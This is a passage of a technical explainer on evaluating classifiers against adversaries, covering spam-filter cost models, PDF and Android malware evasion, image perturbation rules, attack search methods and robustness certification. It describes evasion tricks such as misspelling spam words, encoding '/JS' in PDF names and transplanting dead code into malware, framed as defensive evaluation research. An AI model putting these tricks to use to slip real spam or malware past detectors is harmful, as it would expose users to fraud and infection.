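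All of this assumes that the adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If it sees the outcome before it chooses its message, it faces an ordinary fixed classifier and the benefit of randomizing is gone. The benefit is also lost if the learner draws only once, when it installs the filter, and the adversary can send test messages to find out which filter the learner drew. Even a fresh draw for every email is weak protection against someone who can resend. If a message passes half the time, the probability that at least one of five copies gets through is about 97%.

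A defence that adds noise to its inputs is also randomised. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that the learner can often replace it with a fixed classifier that takes a majority vote over several noise draws saved in advance. The fixed classifier's loss under attack stays close to that of the randomised one. The vote works when most draws give the right label, so it doesn't help in the game with filters A and B, where each one-word disguise fools exactly half the draws.

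An evaluator of a randomised classifier also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that the same altered input may fool the classifier on one random draw and fail on the next, so a fixed list of successful inputs no longer makes sense. The paper therefore counts success per submission. The measured error is then an average over draws and describes an adversary who gets one attempt per message.

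## What the adversary may change, and at what cost

So far the toy spammer could only add words, at a cost of 1 each. Under that rule, the spam containing both "free" and "winner" never got through, whatever the budget. But real spammers can also write "fr3e", which a person reads as "free" but the filter ignores because that spelling isn't on its list.

Suppose the adversary may also respell a word in this way at a cost of 1. With a budget of 2, it can respell "free" in the first spam and add "meeting", which lowers the score from 4 to −1. All four spams now pass and the filter still flags one legitimate email, so the transformed error is 5/10. The table gives the error under several versions of the rules, with the same filter and ten emails.

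| Rules | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding words only | 4/10 | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Adding costs 1, respelling costs 2 | 4/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| Adding costs 1, respelling costs 1 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 |
| Adding costs 1, respelling is free | 5/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 |

Without a filter, there would be only four mistakes on the ten emails, so at 5/10 the filter is worse than having none. Two evaluators who report 4/10 and 5/10 for a budget of 2 may disagree only about how much a misspelling costs a spammer, and a collection of old email doesn't show that cost.

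### The price of a synonym

Lowd and Meek priced changes with a weighted distance, and most later work on spam used the same cost or a variation of it:

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is 1 if the ideal instance contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, x′ᵢ is defined the same way for the altered version, and aᵢ is the adversary's cost of adding or removing that word. If every aᵢ is 1, the total cost is the number of words added or removed.

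A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" removes one word and adds another, so the distance cost is 2. Deleting two words from the sales pitch would cost the same, although the customer would notice that much more. Li and Vorobeychik therefore give each feature i a class Fᵢ, which contains i itself and every feature that can stand in for it, such as a synonym or a version with a letter or two changed. Their substitution cost is

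c(x′, x) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢ|

where the minimum runs over those features j in Fᵢ that the adversary changed. A feature adds nothing to the sum if the adversary changed nothing in its class.

Suppose a class contains only "money" and "cash", both with weight 1, and the adversary replaces "money" in the ideal instance with "cash". The formula compares the old value of "money" with the new value of "cash", which are both 1, and the old value of "cash" with the new value of "money", which are both 0. Neither pair differs, so the swap has a cost of 0. Deleting "money" without replacing it has a cost of 1, as before.

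Allowing free swaps favors the adversary. One of the paper's reviewers observed that with enough substitutions even gullible people would stop believing the email, and asked whether anything bounds the budget. Li and Vorobeychik answered that the choice of classes should account for this in practice, and that they cap the budget for the same reason. They considered the right cap an open question, since nobody could yet say how the response rate to a spam email depends on its wording. In the formula as printed, though, the cap can't limit free swaps, so only the choice of classes can.

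The distance cost errs in the other direction by assigning too high a cost to swaps. Evasion then exceeds the simulated adversary's budget, so it sends its original message, which the filter catches, when a real spammer would have changed a few letters and got through. In Li and Vorobeychik's simulations on Enron email, evasion with letter swaps cost much less under the substitution cost than under the distance cost, and the gap widened as the classes grew.

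Lowering the cost of an attack doesn't always cause many more errors. Another reviewer noted that, for the same budget, the substitution cost didn't seem to hurt the classifiers much more than the distance cost. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the difference tends to be largest at a middling budget, which was 5 in their experiments, because a very small budget prevents effective attacks under either cost and a large one allows them under both. They had also limited the main plots to changes of one or two letters, and larger classes hurt the classifiers more. In the toy table, too, the rows where respelling costs 1 and 2 differ at a budget of 2 and agree at budgets of 1 and 3.

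### Words the filter leaves out

Respelling works because "fr3e" isn't on the filter's word list. The learner decides how long that list is, usually by ranking candidate words and keeping the best. This step, called feature selection, is standard practice because a classifier with too many features can fit chance patterns in its training data.

Li and Vorobeychik ranked words by how much their frequency differed between benign and malicious messages, kept the top n, and trained a classifier on those. They found that the best n tends to be larger once an adversary responds. A rare word can't rank high because its frequency is close to zero in both groups. Most misspellings are rare, so the learner tends to drop the words a spammer would switch to.

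They used three data sets, each with five rounds of training and testing.

| Data | Training instances | Test instances | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 | 2,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-Spam email | 1,158 | 289 | 5 to 500 |
| Internet advertisements | 476 | 119 | 5 to 200 |

On each they trained naive Bayes, a neural network and two support vector machines, one with a straight decision boundary and one with a curved one. The adversary could make unlimited queries, and its changes were measured by either the distance cost or the substitution cost. The shift to more features tended to appear under both costs. Textbooks split a classifier's error into bias, which comes from a model too simple for the problem, and variance, which comes from fitting the training data too closely. Li and Vorobeychik propose evasion as a third source of error. Dropping features reduces variance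 but makes evasion easier.

The evidence for the shift is weaker than the idea behind it. A third reviewer saw no shift in most of the plots. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the clean-error curve is often nearly flat over a range of feature counts, and that they had followed the common principle of picking the smallest count that reaches the minimum. They didn't claim the effect was universal. Part of the shift therefore depends on how one breaks ties between feature counts. Where the curve is flat, keeping the extra words barely raises a learner's error on clean data and may help a good deal against an adversary.

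Another remedy is to merge the words in a class into one feature, which is 1 if the email contains any of them. If the toy filter merged all spellings of "free", and all spellings of "winner", respelling would no longer lower the score and the error would return to 4/10. On the Enron data, a classifier with merged features often made significantly fewer errors than both versions of Brückner and Scheffer's leader-follower filter that Li and Vorobeychik tried. On Ling-Spam it did relatively poorly, although an ordinary support vector machine already had a fairly low error there. Li and Vorobeychik say only that the difference depends on the data. One plausible reason is that merging discards information. For example, a filter that merges "cash" and "cast", which are one letter apart, can't use the difference between them.

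### A budget or a trade-off

A hard budget makes the adversary's decision all or nothing. In their 2018 article, Li and Vorobeychik also describe an adversary with no fixed limit, who weighs the cost of each change against how benign the result looks. If f(x′) is the classifier's score, with higher scores more suspicious, this adversary minimises

f(x′) + c(x′, x)

and goes back to the original message if the result still doesn't pass. The sum is a stand-in for their exact objective, which gives no credit for lowering a score that stays on the malicious side.

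Against a linear filter, the adversary adds each word that lowers the score by more than the word costs. Suppose the toy spammer can only add words and each costs 1.5. It adds "meeting", which lowers the score by 2, but not "report", which lowers it by only 1. Two more spams get through, which raises the error from the clean 2/10 to 4/10. If each word costs 0.5, the spammer adds both, even where one would have been enough. If each costs 3, it adds neither, and the error stays at 2/10.

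This is a sensible model of a spammer who wants a margin because they aren't sure where the threshold lies or expect the learner to move it. It is awkward for comparing classifiers, because it subtracts costs from scores as if they were in the same units. Multiplying every number in the toy filter by 10 doesn't change how it labels any email. But "report" now lowers the score by 10 and "meeting" by 20, so at a cost of 3 per word the adversary adds both, and the error rises from 2/10 to 4/10. Two classifiers that give identical labels can thus have different errors under this adversary, whereas under a hard budget their errors are the same as long as the adversary finds the lowest-cost version that passes. The trade-off also sets no limit on the total change, so an adversary may add a thousand words if each lowers the score by more than it costs.

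### Feature vectors and files that have to work

If a spam filter uses a list of ones and zeros to mark which words appear in an email, the adversary can write an email to match almost any such list. A malware detector extracts features from a file, such as its size or whether it contains a certain kind of object. An evaluator can quickly simulate an attack by changing these features directly, but there may be no file with the new values, or the file may no longer do any harm.

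Tong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, illustrate the problem with PDF files, which can carry malicious code. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attack that adds an object while reducing the size feature may be impossible. Distance is also a poor guide to whether the malware still works. An attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing without affecting the malware, but removing a single JavaScript tag may disable it.

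They tested how much this matters on four detectors, all support vector machines. SL2013 and Hidost use the structure of the PDF, which is a tree of objects. Each feature records whether a certain path through the tree exists. SL2013 has 6,087 features and Hidost has 961. The other two are versions of the PDFRate detector, with 135 features based on the file's content and metadata, such as counts of certain keywords. One version uses the feature values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

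The attack on real files used EvadeML, a program that repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF and keeps the most promising variants. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, to check that it is still malicious. Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on 100 malicious test files and, for each detector, counted the files for which it found no variant that evaded detection. They then retrained the detectors on altered malware and ran EvadeML again. In one version of the retraining, the altered malware came from EvadeML itself, and in another it came from a simulated adversary that changed feature values directly and was penalised by the squared distance between the original and altered values.

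| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on altered feature vectors | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2% | 100% | n/a | 96% |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

The percentages are the share of the 100 files that EvadeML failed to get through. For the two structural detectors, an adversary who changes feature vectors was a poor substitute for one who changes files. Both detectors improved, but EvadeML still got 38 files past SL2013 and 30 past Hidost. It got none past PDFRate. Whether changing feature vectors was good enough depended on which features the detector used, so an evaluator can't tell from the method alone.

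The fourth column comes from a small correction to the rules. Tong and colleagues looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. They deleted the objects in a malicious PDF one at a time and ran what was left in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour stopped, they put a harmless object in the same place and tested again. If the behaviour was still absent, they counted the corresponding feature as conserved for that file. They then used a voting rule to combine the results from many files into one list.

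The lists were short, with eight features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the zero-or-not version of PDFRate. One of these features is the path /OpenAction/JS, which leads to JavaScript that runs when somebody opens the file. When the simulated adversary could not change these features, robustness rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost.

Ordinary feature selection would not have found the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. Such methods select whatever separates past malware from past harmless files, which is often something attackers haven't bothered to do but could start doing at any time, such as filling in the author's name.

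It isn't clear how exact the list has to be. An expert would have guessed roughly the shorter list with only the JavaScript-related features. That list did better than the full one on SL2013 (100%) but much worse on Hidost (53%).

A conserved feature can also stop being conserved. The PDF format lets an author write any character of a name as a numerical code, so "/JS" can become "/#4a#53". A PDF reader treats the two as the same, but the software that extracted PDFRate's features did not. The substitution is like "fr3e", except that the adversary loses nothing by it and the victim never sees it. Tong and colleagues used it against a version of PDFRate that relied only on its four conserved features, and every file evaded detection. The version that kept all its features, and used the conserved ones only to restrict the simulated adversary during retraining, still caught 98%.

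Working with real files is risky because one attack program explores only some of the changes that real attackers could make. The detectors retrained on EvadeML's files did very well against EvadeML, but MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, evaded most of them every time. (MalGAN doesn't produce actual PDFs, but Tong and colleagues argue that an attacker could easily add the corresponding objects.) The detectors retrained on feature vectors, with the conserved features held fixed, caught everything MalGAN produced. A rough description of all possible changes can therefore be a better guide than a perfect simulation of a few, provided that it excludes the impossible changes that matter most.

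### What counts as a valid change to a program

The most careful account of the rules for real objects comes from Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They ask anyone who designs an attack to specify four things:

- the changes that the adversary can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it;
- what the altered object must still do, and the tests that check this, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike;
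- what would make the object look genuine to a person who inspects it;
- which clean-up steps the attack has to survive, such as a tool that removes unused code before the classifier sees the program.

The list is also useful for text. The rules that Salman and colleagues set for altering spam text messages cover the first two items and much of the third. The fourth would matter if an operator ran a spelling corrector before the filter, because the corrector would undo many of their one-character changes.

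Changing a real program usually has side effects. An attacker who wants a malicious app to contain some harmless-looking function call must also add the call's parameters and the code it depends on, and these may switch on other features. If x is the original feature vector and δ the change the attacker wanted, the new app has the features

x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. They can make the app look more malicious or less, and the attacker generally can't work them out in advance.

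Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if there is a successful attack on the feature vector. They also prove that a successful attack on the feature vector guarantees a real one if the attacker can produce every permitted vector exactly, with no side effects. This condition holds for digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but usually not for software.

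An evaluator can rule out every real attack at once by proving that no permitted feature vector evades the classifier. But this works only if the permitted vectors include everything that real changes can produce. Evaluators often cap the number of changed features, and a real attacker may have no reason to respect that cap.

The paper's experiment shows how misleading such a cap can be. It tested an attack on DREBIN, a linear classifier for Android malware, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack took pieces of code from harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones. Each piece was set to run only under a condition that is always false but is hard for an analysis tool to recognize as false, so the new code never ran and the malware behaved as before. The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from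 2017 and 2018.

The attack succeeded on every malicious app that either classifier had originally caught, excluding those on which the transplanting software crashed. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, over 50 on average. An earlier attack on Android malware changed at most 20, and under that limit Sec-SVM would probably have looked much stronger. But a transplant adds many features at once, and measures such as the size of the finished apps differed little between the two targets. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the robustness of the defence.

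The defence also made the classifier worse at detecting unaltered malware. Of 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN caught 5,330 before any attack, while Sec-SVM, the hardened version, caught 4,108. Sec-SVM therefore missed 31%, compared with DREBIN's 10%. In return, it made attackers change features that took them very little effort to change.

### Small changes to pictures

Most image research lets the adversary replace a test picture x with any x + δ for which the size of δ, measured by some norm, is at most ε. The permitted pictures form a "ball" around x. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and l0 is the number of changed pixels. With equal weights, the weighted distance for spam is the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

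The rule is practical because, if ε is small enough, the altered picture still shows the same thing, so the evaluator knows its correct label without asking anyone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that the rule also defines a precise quantity that can in principle be computed.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that this game describes hardly any real attackers. They sort attackers by what each attacker can submit and look for a realistic example of each type.

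| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version of a given input that nobody can tell from the original | none found |
| A visibly altered version with the same content | a pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks like a genuine input to a person | a disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a certain content or payload | spam, malware |
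| Anything at all | a fake face held up to a stolen phone |

The small-norm rule comes closest to requiring that the changed input be indistinguishable from the original. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no convincing example of an attack that has to meet this requirement. People who watch a pirated boxing match, for instance, don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a large border. Nor does an attacker need small changes to a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, the usual example, since the attacker could knock the sign over.

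Even if an attacker did need to be inconspicuous, a norm would be the wrong measure. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, yet for most pictures it is a large change in any of these norms. Two altered pictures can also be equally far from the original in the l2 norm even though one looks untouched and the other is obviously damaged.

Gilmer and colleagues then tested the strongest known defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defence was a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit but altered only the background, leaving the digit and a margin around it untouched. A person could still read every digit, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. An attacker who drew a random line across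 the picture needed no knowledge of the classifier and typically found a mistake within about six tries.

They add that a defence can make things worse for its owner. An attacker who is free to choose the starting picture can submit ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong, and many defences against small changes raise the clean error, which makes such mistakes easier to find. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate subsection. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers turn up. The paper reproduces an example in which one defended image classifier beats an undefended one only if attackers who follow the assumed rule are present at least 7.1% of the time.

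Goodfellow also wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with Carlini and others, and they defend the small-norm rule there as a minimum. They accept that the rule is "highly limited" and that passing the test doesn't imply robustness to realistic attackers. But they think a classifier that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

For images, the worst-case error inside the small ball is a lower bound on the worst-case error over the realistic transformation set. An attacker who may alter a picture heavily may also alter it slightly, so the realistic set contains the ball, and enlarging a set cannot reduce the worst-case error. An error of 40% inside the ball therefore guarantees at least 40% over the realistic set, but a low error such as 2% doesn't rule out one as high as 100%.

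For software, the argument has a gap, because a ball of feature vectors includes some that no working program has. Tong and colleagues' simulated adversary found feature vectors that evaded the zero-or-not version of PDFRate, and retraining took several rounds to deal with them, yet EvadeML couldn't get a single real file past the original detector. A different attack on real files, which imitated the PDFs that the detector scored as most harmless, later had some success. So the failure on feature vectors correctly indicated that real files could evade the detector, but one attack on one detector is weak evidence for the argument's "almost certainly".

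The small-norm test is most useful for showing that an image classifier is weak. Passing it supports only the claim that the classifier is robust to changes the stated rule allows. Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to respect the scope of that claim too. An attacker who fools a defence with changes larger than it was built for has learned something useful about its limits but has not broken it. By that standard, the background attack did not break the MNIST defence, because its designers had claimed robustness only to changes of at most 0.3 per pixel.

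## Computing the adversary's best move

Once the evaluator has fixed the permitted changes and the budget, they must find the best attack within those limits. For the toy filter, this took a few sums by hand. But an adversary who may add any combination of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ options, too many for any computer to try. Evaluators therefore use shortcuts, some of which are guaranteed to find the best attack or one close to it, while others may miss it entirely.

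### The cheapest disguise as a knapsack problem

The score in a naive Bayes filter is the total of the words' weights, or log-odds, and a spam's gap is the amount by which that total exceeds the threshold. Each change the adversary could make has a known cost and lowers the total by a known amount, so Dalvi and colleagues wrote the adversary's task as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

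minimise Σ cᵢdᵢ

subject to Σ rᵢdᵢ ≥ gap, with each dᵢ equal to 0 or 1

Here cᵢ is the cost of change i, rᵢ is how much it reduces the log-odds, and dᵢ is 1 if the adversary makes the change.

Finding the adversary's best move against a naive Bayes filter is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Any knapsack problem can be rewritten as an attack on such a filter, so finding the best attack is at least as hard in general. It is therefore NP-hard, meaning that a fast exact method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of notoriously difficult problems.

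Three words are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a spam exceeds the threshold by 3 and the adversary pays by the letter. (Dalvi and colleagues tested a rule like this, with a budget of 200 characters.)

| Word to add | Lowers the score by | Cost in letters | Reduction per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 2.5 | 7 | 0.36 |
| report | 1.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| agenda | 1.5 | 6 | 0.25 |

A greedy search adds the word with the best value first. Here it adds "meeting", which leaves the score 0.5 too high, and then "report", for a total of 13 letters. But "report" and "agenda" together lower the score by exactly the required 3 and use only 12 letters. If the adversary can add at most 12 letters, an evaluator who relies on the greedy search will count this spam as caught even though an adversary could get it past the classifier.

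Dynamic programming avoids this mistake by solving small versions of the problem first. It measures all reductions in equal units, here 0.5, so the words lower the score by 5, 3 and 3 units and the gap is 6. Let C(i, w) be the lowest cost of lowering the score by at least w units with only the first i words. Then

C(i, w) = the smaller of C(i−1, w) and cᵢ + C(i−1, w − rᵢ)

The first option leaves word i out and the second adds it. The cost is 0 once w is 0 or less.

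| Words allowed | Cost of 1–3 units | Cost of 4–5 units | Cost of 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| report | 6 | impossible | impossible |
| report, agenda | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| report, agenda, meeting | 6 | 7 | 12 |

For the last entry, leaving "meeting" out costs 12. Adding it costs 13 in total, 7 for the word and 6 for the one unit still needed, so the method leaves it out.

The running time grows with the number of units in the gap times the number of possible changes. With 1,000 words and a gap of 500 units, that is about 500,000 steps. Real log-odds are rarely exact multiples of the unit, so they have to be rounded. A smaller unit gives a more accurate answer but takes proportionally longer. Rounding can make a disguise fall just short of fooling the filter, which the evaluator can catch by running the finished message through it.

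Dalvi and colleagues' attack took around half a second per email when the adversary minimized the number of letters added. It took less than 5 milliseconds when the adversary minimized the number of words added, because greedily adding the words that lower the score most is then optimal. The attack also uses a quick test to skip emails that can't be disguised within the adversary's limit. In the example, no word lowers the score by more than 0.36 per letter, so an adversary limited to 8 letters can't close a gap of 3 and no search is needed.

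### An adversary who can only send queries

The integer program requires the filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, a companion to their paper on good words, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how well an adversary can do without them. Their adversary knows which features the classifier uses and has one message that the classifier flags and one that it lets through. It can learn more only by submitting inputs and seeing their labels. Its goal is to find an input that the classifier lets through and that is close to the message it would most like to send, which is a narrower task than reconstructing the whole classifier.

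An adversary can easily learn the relative weights of a linear classifier whose features can take any numerical value. It starts with a flagged input and a benign one, and changes the flagged input's features one at a time to match the benign one until the label flips. The last feature it changed must affect the label. By adjusting that feature in smaller and smaller steps, the adversary gets very close to the boundary between the two labels. It then measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the label again, and calculates the relative weights from these distances.

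The best attack then changes only the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost. Suppose the score must fall by 6, and two features lower it by 3 and by 2 per unit, each at a cost of 1 per unit. Changing the first feature by two units costs 2, and using the second for any part of the reduction costs more. Lowd and Meek prove that the adversary can find an attack whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the minimum, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

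Words are harder because an email either contains a word or doesn't, so the adversary can't push one feature as far as it likes. Even finding out whether a given word ever affects the label is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek's method for this case starts at the benign message and works back towards the ideal spam:

1. List every difference between the current message and the ideal spam.
2. Undo any difference that isn't needed for the message to pass.
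3. If one new change can replace two existing ones and the message still passes, make the replacement.
4. Repeat until neither step helps.

The toy spam contains only "free", and the known legitimate email contains only "meeting" and "report", so they differ in three words. Starting from the legitimate email, the adversary adds "free", and the message still passes, with a score of −1. It then removes "meeting", but the filter flags the message, so it puts the word back. Finally, it removes "report", and the message passes with a score of 0. After three queries, the adversary has found the disguise that changes the spam least, which is to add "meeting".

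If every change costs the same and the classifier is linear, the final message has at most twice as many changes as the disguise with the fewest changes. To lower the score enough with fewer than half as many changes, a disguise would need at least one change that lowers it by more than the two least useful changes in the final message combined. Step 3 would already have replaced those two changes with that one.

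If the search ends with seven changes, this guarantee means that any successful disguise needs at least four. The spam gets through when the budget is seven or more and is provably caught when it is three or less. The search doesn't determine the outcome for a budget of four, five or six.

Lowd and Meek tried the method on their two Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list.

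| Filter | Words the adversary could use | Median changes | Median cost relative to the optimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

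The cost never exceeded 1.5 times the optimum, below the guaranteed limit of 2. These figures exclude the runs in which the adversary never found a single word that flipped the label (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek think a different pair of starting emails would usually have solved this.

The query counts matter more for an evaluation. "Polynomially many" queries can mean a quarter of a million test emails to disguise one message. Lowd and Meek's search would hardly have begun with the query budgets of 5 and 10 that Li and Vorobeychik used. Lowd and Meek designed the search to be easy to analyse, and they say that an adversary who knows something about spam could succeed with far fewer queries.

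### Changing one feature at a time

Neither method's guarantee extends to nonlinear classifiers, such as neural networks. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) proposed coordinate-greedy search for these in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. It uses the trade-off adversary from the previous section, who minimises the classifier's score plus the cost of the changes. The search repeatedly picks a feature at random, tries every value it could take, and keeps the one that gives the lowest total. It stops when the total has almost stopped improving.

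This works with any classifier that returns a score, but it can get stuck. For example, "meeting" and "report" might have no effect on a filter's score separately but lower it by 3 when they appear together. Adding each word has a cost of 1. A spam message with a score of 2 could get through with both words added. A search that starts from the original message and adds one word at a time never finds this move, because adding either word alone raises the cost without lowering the score.

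The remedy is to rerun the search from random starting points. In this example, a random start includes both words a quarter of the time, and the search then keeps them. Half the time it includes one word, and the search succeeds if it considers the missing word before it drops the other, which happens in half of those cases. Each restart succeeds with probability 1/2, so the chance that ten restarts all fail is about one in a thousand. If the filter responded only to a combination of twenty words, a random start would rarely be close enough to that combination for the search to find it.

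Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge that random restarts can be exponentially slow in general. In their tests, the chance of missing the best attack fell quickly, and a few restarts were enough. This result is encouraging for the classifiers they tested, but an evaluator with a new, more complicated classifier usually can't repeat the check because it requires already knowing the best attack.

### Projected gradient descent

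A picture has thousands of pixels, and adjusting them one at a time is slow. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, adjusts all of them at once. It uses the gradient of the classifier's loss, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attack works as follows:

1. Start from the original picture x, or from a random picture within the permitted range around it.
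2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label y.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range of valid brightness, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and check whether the label has changed.
6. If it hasn't, start again from another random picture.

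As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y))

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and Π the projection. Take a pixel with a brightness of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps, and the projection cancels the fifth. If the gradient changes direction on the way, the pixel turns back.

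The amount of computation spent on the attack varies widely. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 20 steps for its standard test with this limit. For one benchmark in a contest between verification programs, the designers used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, or up to 100,000 gradient computations per picture, to remove pictures on which an attack already succeeded (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

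A gradient attack can fail even when a successful change exists. The gradient only describes the loss near the current picture, so the search can stop at a point where every small step lowers the loss and miss a higher one elsewhere. The attack also needs inputs that can change gradually. An email either contains the word "meeting" or doesn't, so searches over individual features remain useful for text.

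### A lower and an upper bound

All these attacks stand in the same relation to the worst-case error. Let M be the number of malicious test instances. Let A be the number for which some attack found a permitted version, within the budget, that the classifier labels benign. Let V be the number for which somebody has proved that no such version exists. With FP and n as before,

(FP + A)/n ≤ worst-case error ≤ (FP + M − V)/n

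The left side is the transformed error and the right side is a certified upper bound. Instances in neither A nor V are undecided.

A successful attack is a counterexample to the claim that a classifier is robust. Anyone can verify it, however the attacker found it, by running the classifier on the altered input and checking that the rules allow the change. A failed attack does not prove that the classifier is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. For the same reason, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats accuracy under attack as an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

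This also means an evaluator can combine attacks freely. If an instance counts as missed whenever any attack succeeds, adding an attack can raise the lower bound but never reduce it. AutoAttack, a widely used package of several attacks on image classifiers, works this way. The lower bound holds only for valid attacks, though. If an attack changes a malware detector's features in a way that no working file could match, the measured error may exceed the worst-case error.

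For the toy filter, when the adversary may only add words and has a budget of 2, A is 3 and V is 1, because no addition gets the spam with "free" and "winner" through. Both sides therefore equal 4/10. Simple arithmetic is enough for such proofs with a linear filter, but generally not with a neural network.

### Proving that no attack exists

To certify a neural network on one input, a verifier looks for the smallest margin over all permitted versions of that input. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so if the smallest margin is positive, no permitted change alters the label. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which compute this minimum exactly, from incomplete ones, which compute a lower bound on it that takes less computation. A positive value from either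 kind proves that the label cannot change, but an incomplete verifier can return a negative value even when the true minimum is positive.

Interval bound propagation is the incomplete method that needs the least computation. It replaces each input with the range of values the adversary could give it, and computes the resulting range at every layer of the network. Suppose a pixel can be anywhere from 0 to 1, two parts of the network each copy it, and the margin is the first copy minus the second plus 0.6. The copies are always equal, so the true margin is always 0.6. But interval bound propagation treats the copies as independent, so it includes the case where the first is 0 and the second is 1, and gives a lower bound of −0.4.

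Complete verifiers get around this by splitting the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. If the verifier treats p from 0 to 0.5 and p from 0.5 to 1 as separate cases, the copies can differ by at most 0.5 in each, the margin is at least 0.1, and the proof succeeds. In a large network the verifier may have to split repeatedly, and each round can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the network.

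The 2026 competition gives an idea of how much computing time this takes. One benchmark uses networks of only 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When researchers first verified them, some proofs took days and others never finished; the competition now allows 116 seconds for each. For networks that classify pictures into 100 or 200 categories, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the limit is 100 seconds per picture. The benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, uses networks shrunk to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters to make verification feasible. The competition also includes malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters.

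One benchmark tests the verifiers themselves. Its designers planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent has trouble finding, so a verifier with a bug may wrongly declare the network safe. An evaluator who treated failed attacks as proof of safety would make the same mistake. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

A proof also covers only the set of inputs that the verifier received. In the competition's sentence-classification benchmark, the designers generated variants of each sentence, turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing them all. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the right label throughout the box, but a paraphrase that the designers didn't generate may fall outside it.

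Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large for a verifier, but the learner has to change the classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the input hardly affects the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote by much. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability of at least p > 1/2 on a noisy copy, no change whose l2 norm is below

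σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The learner has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

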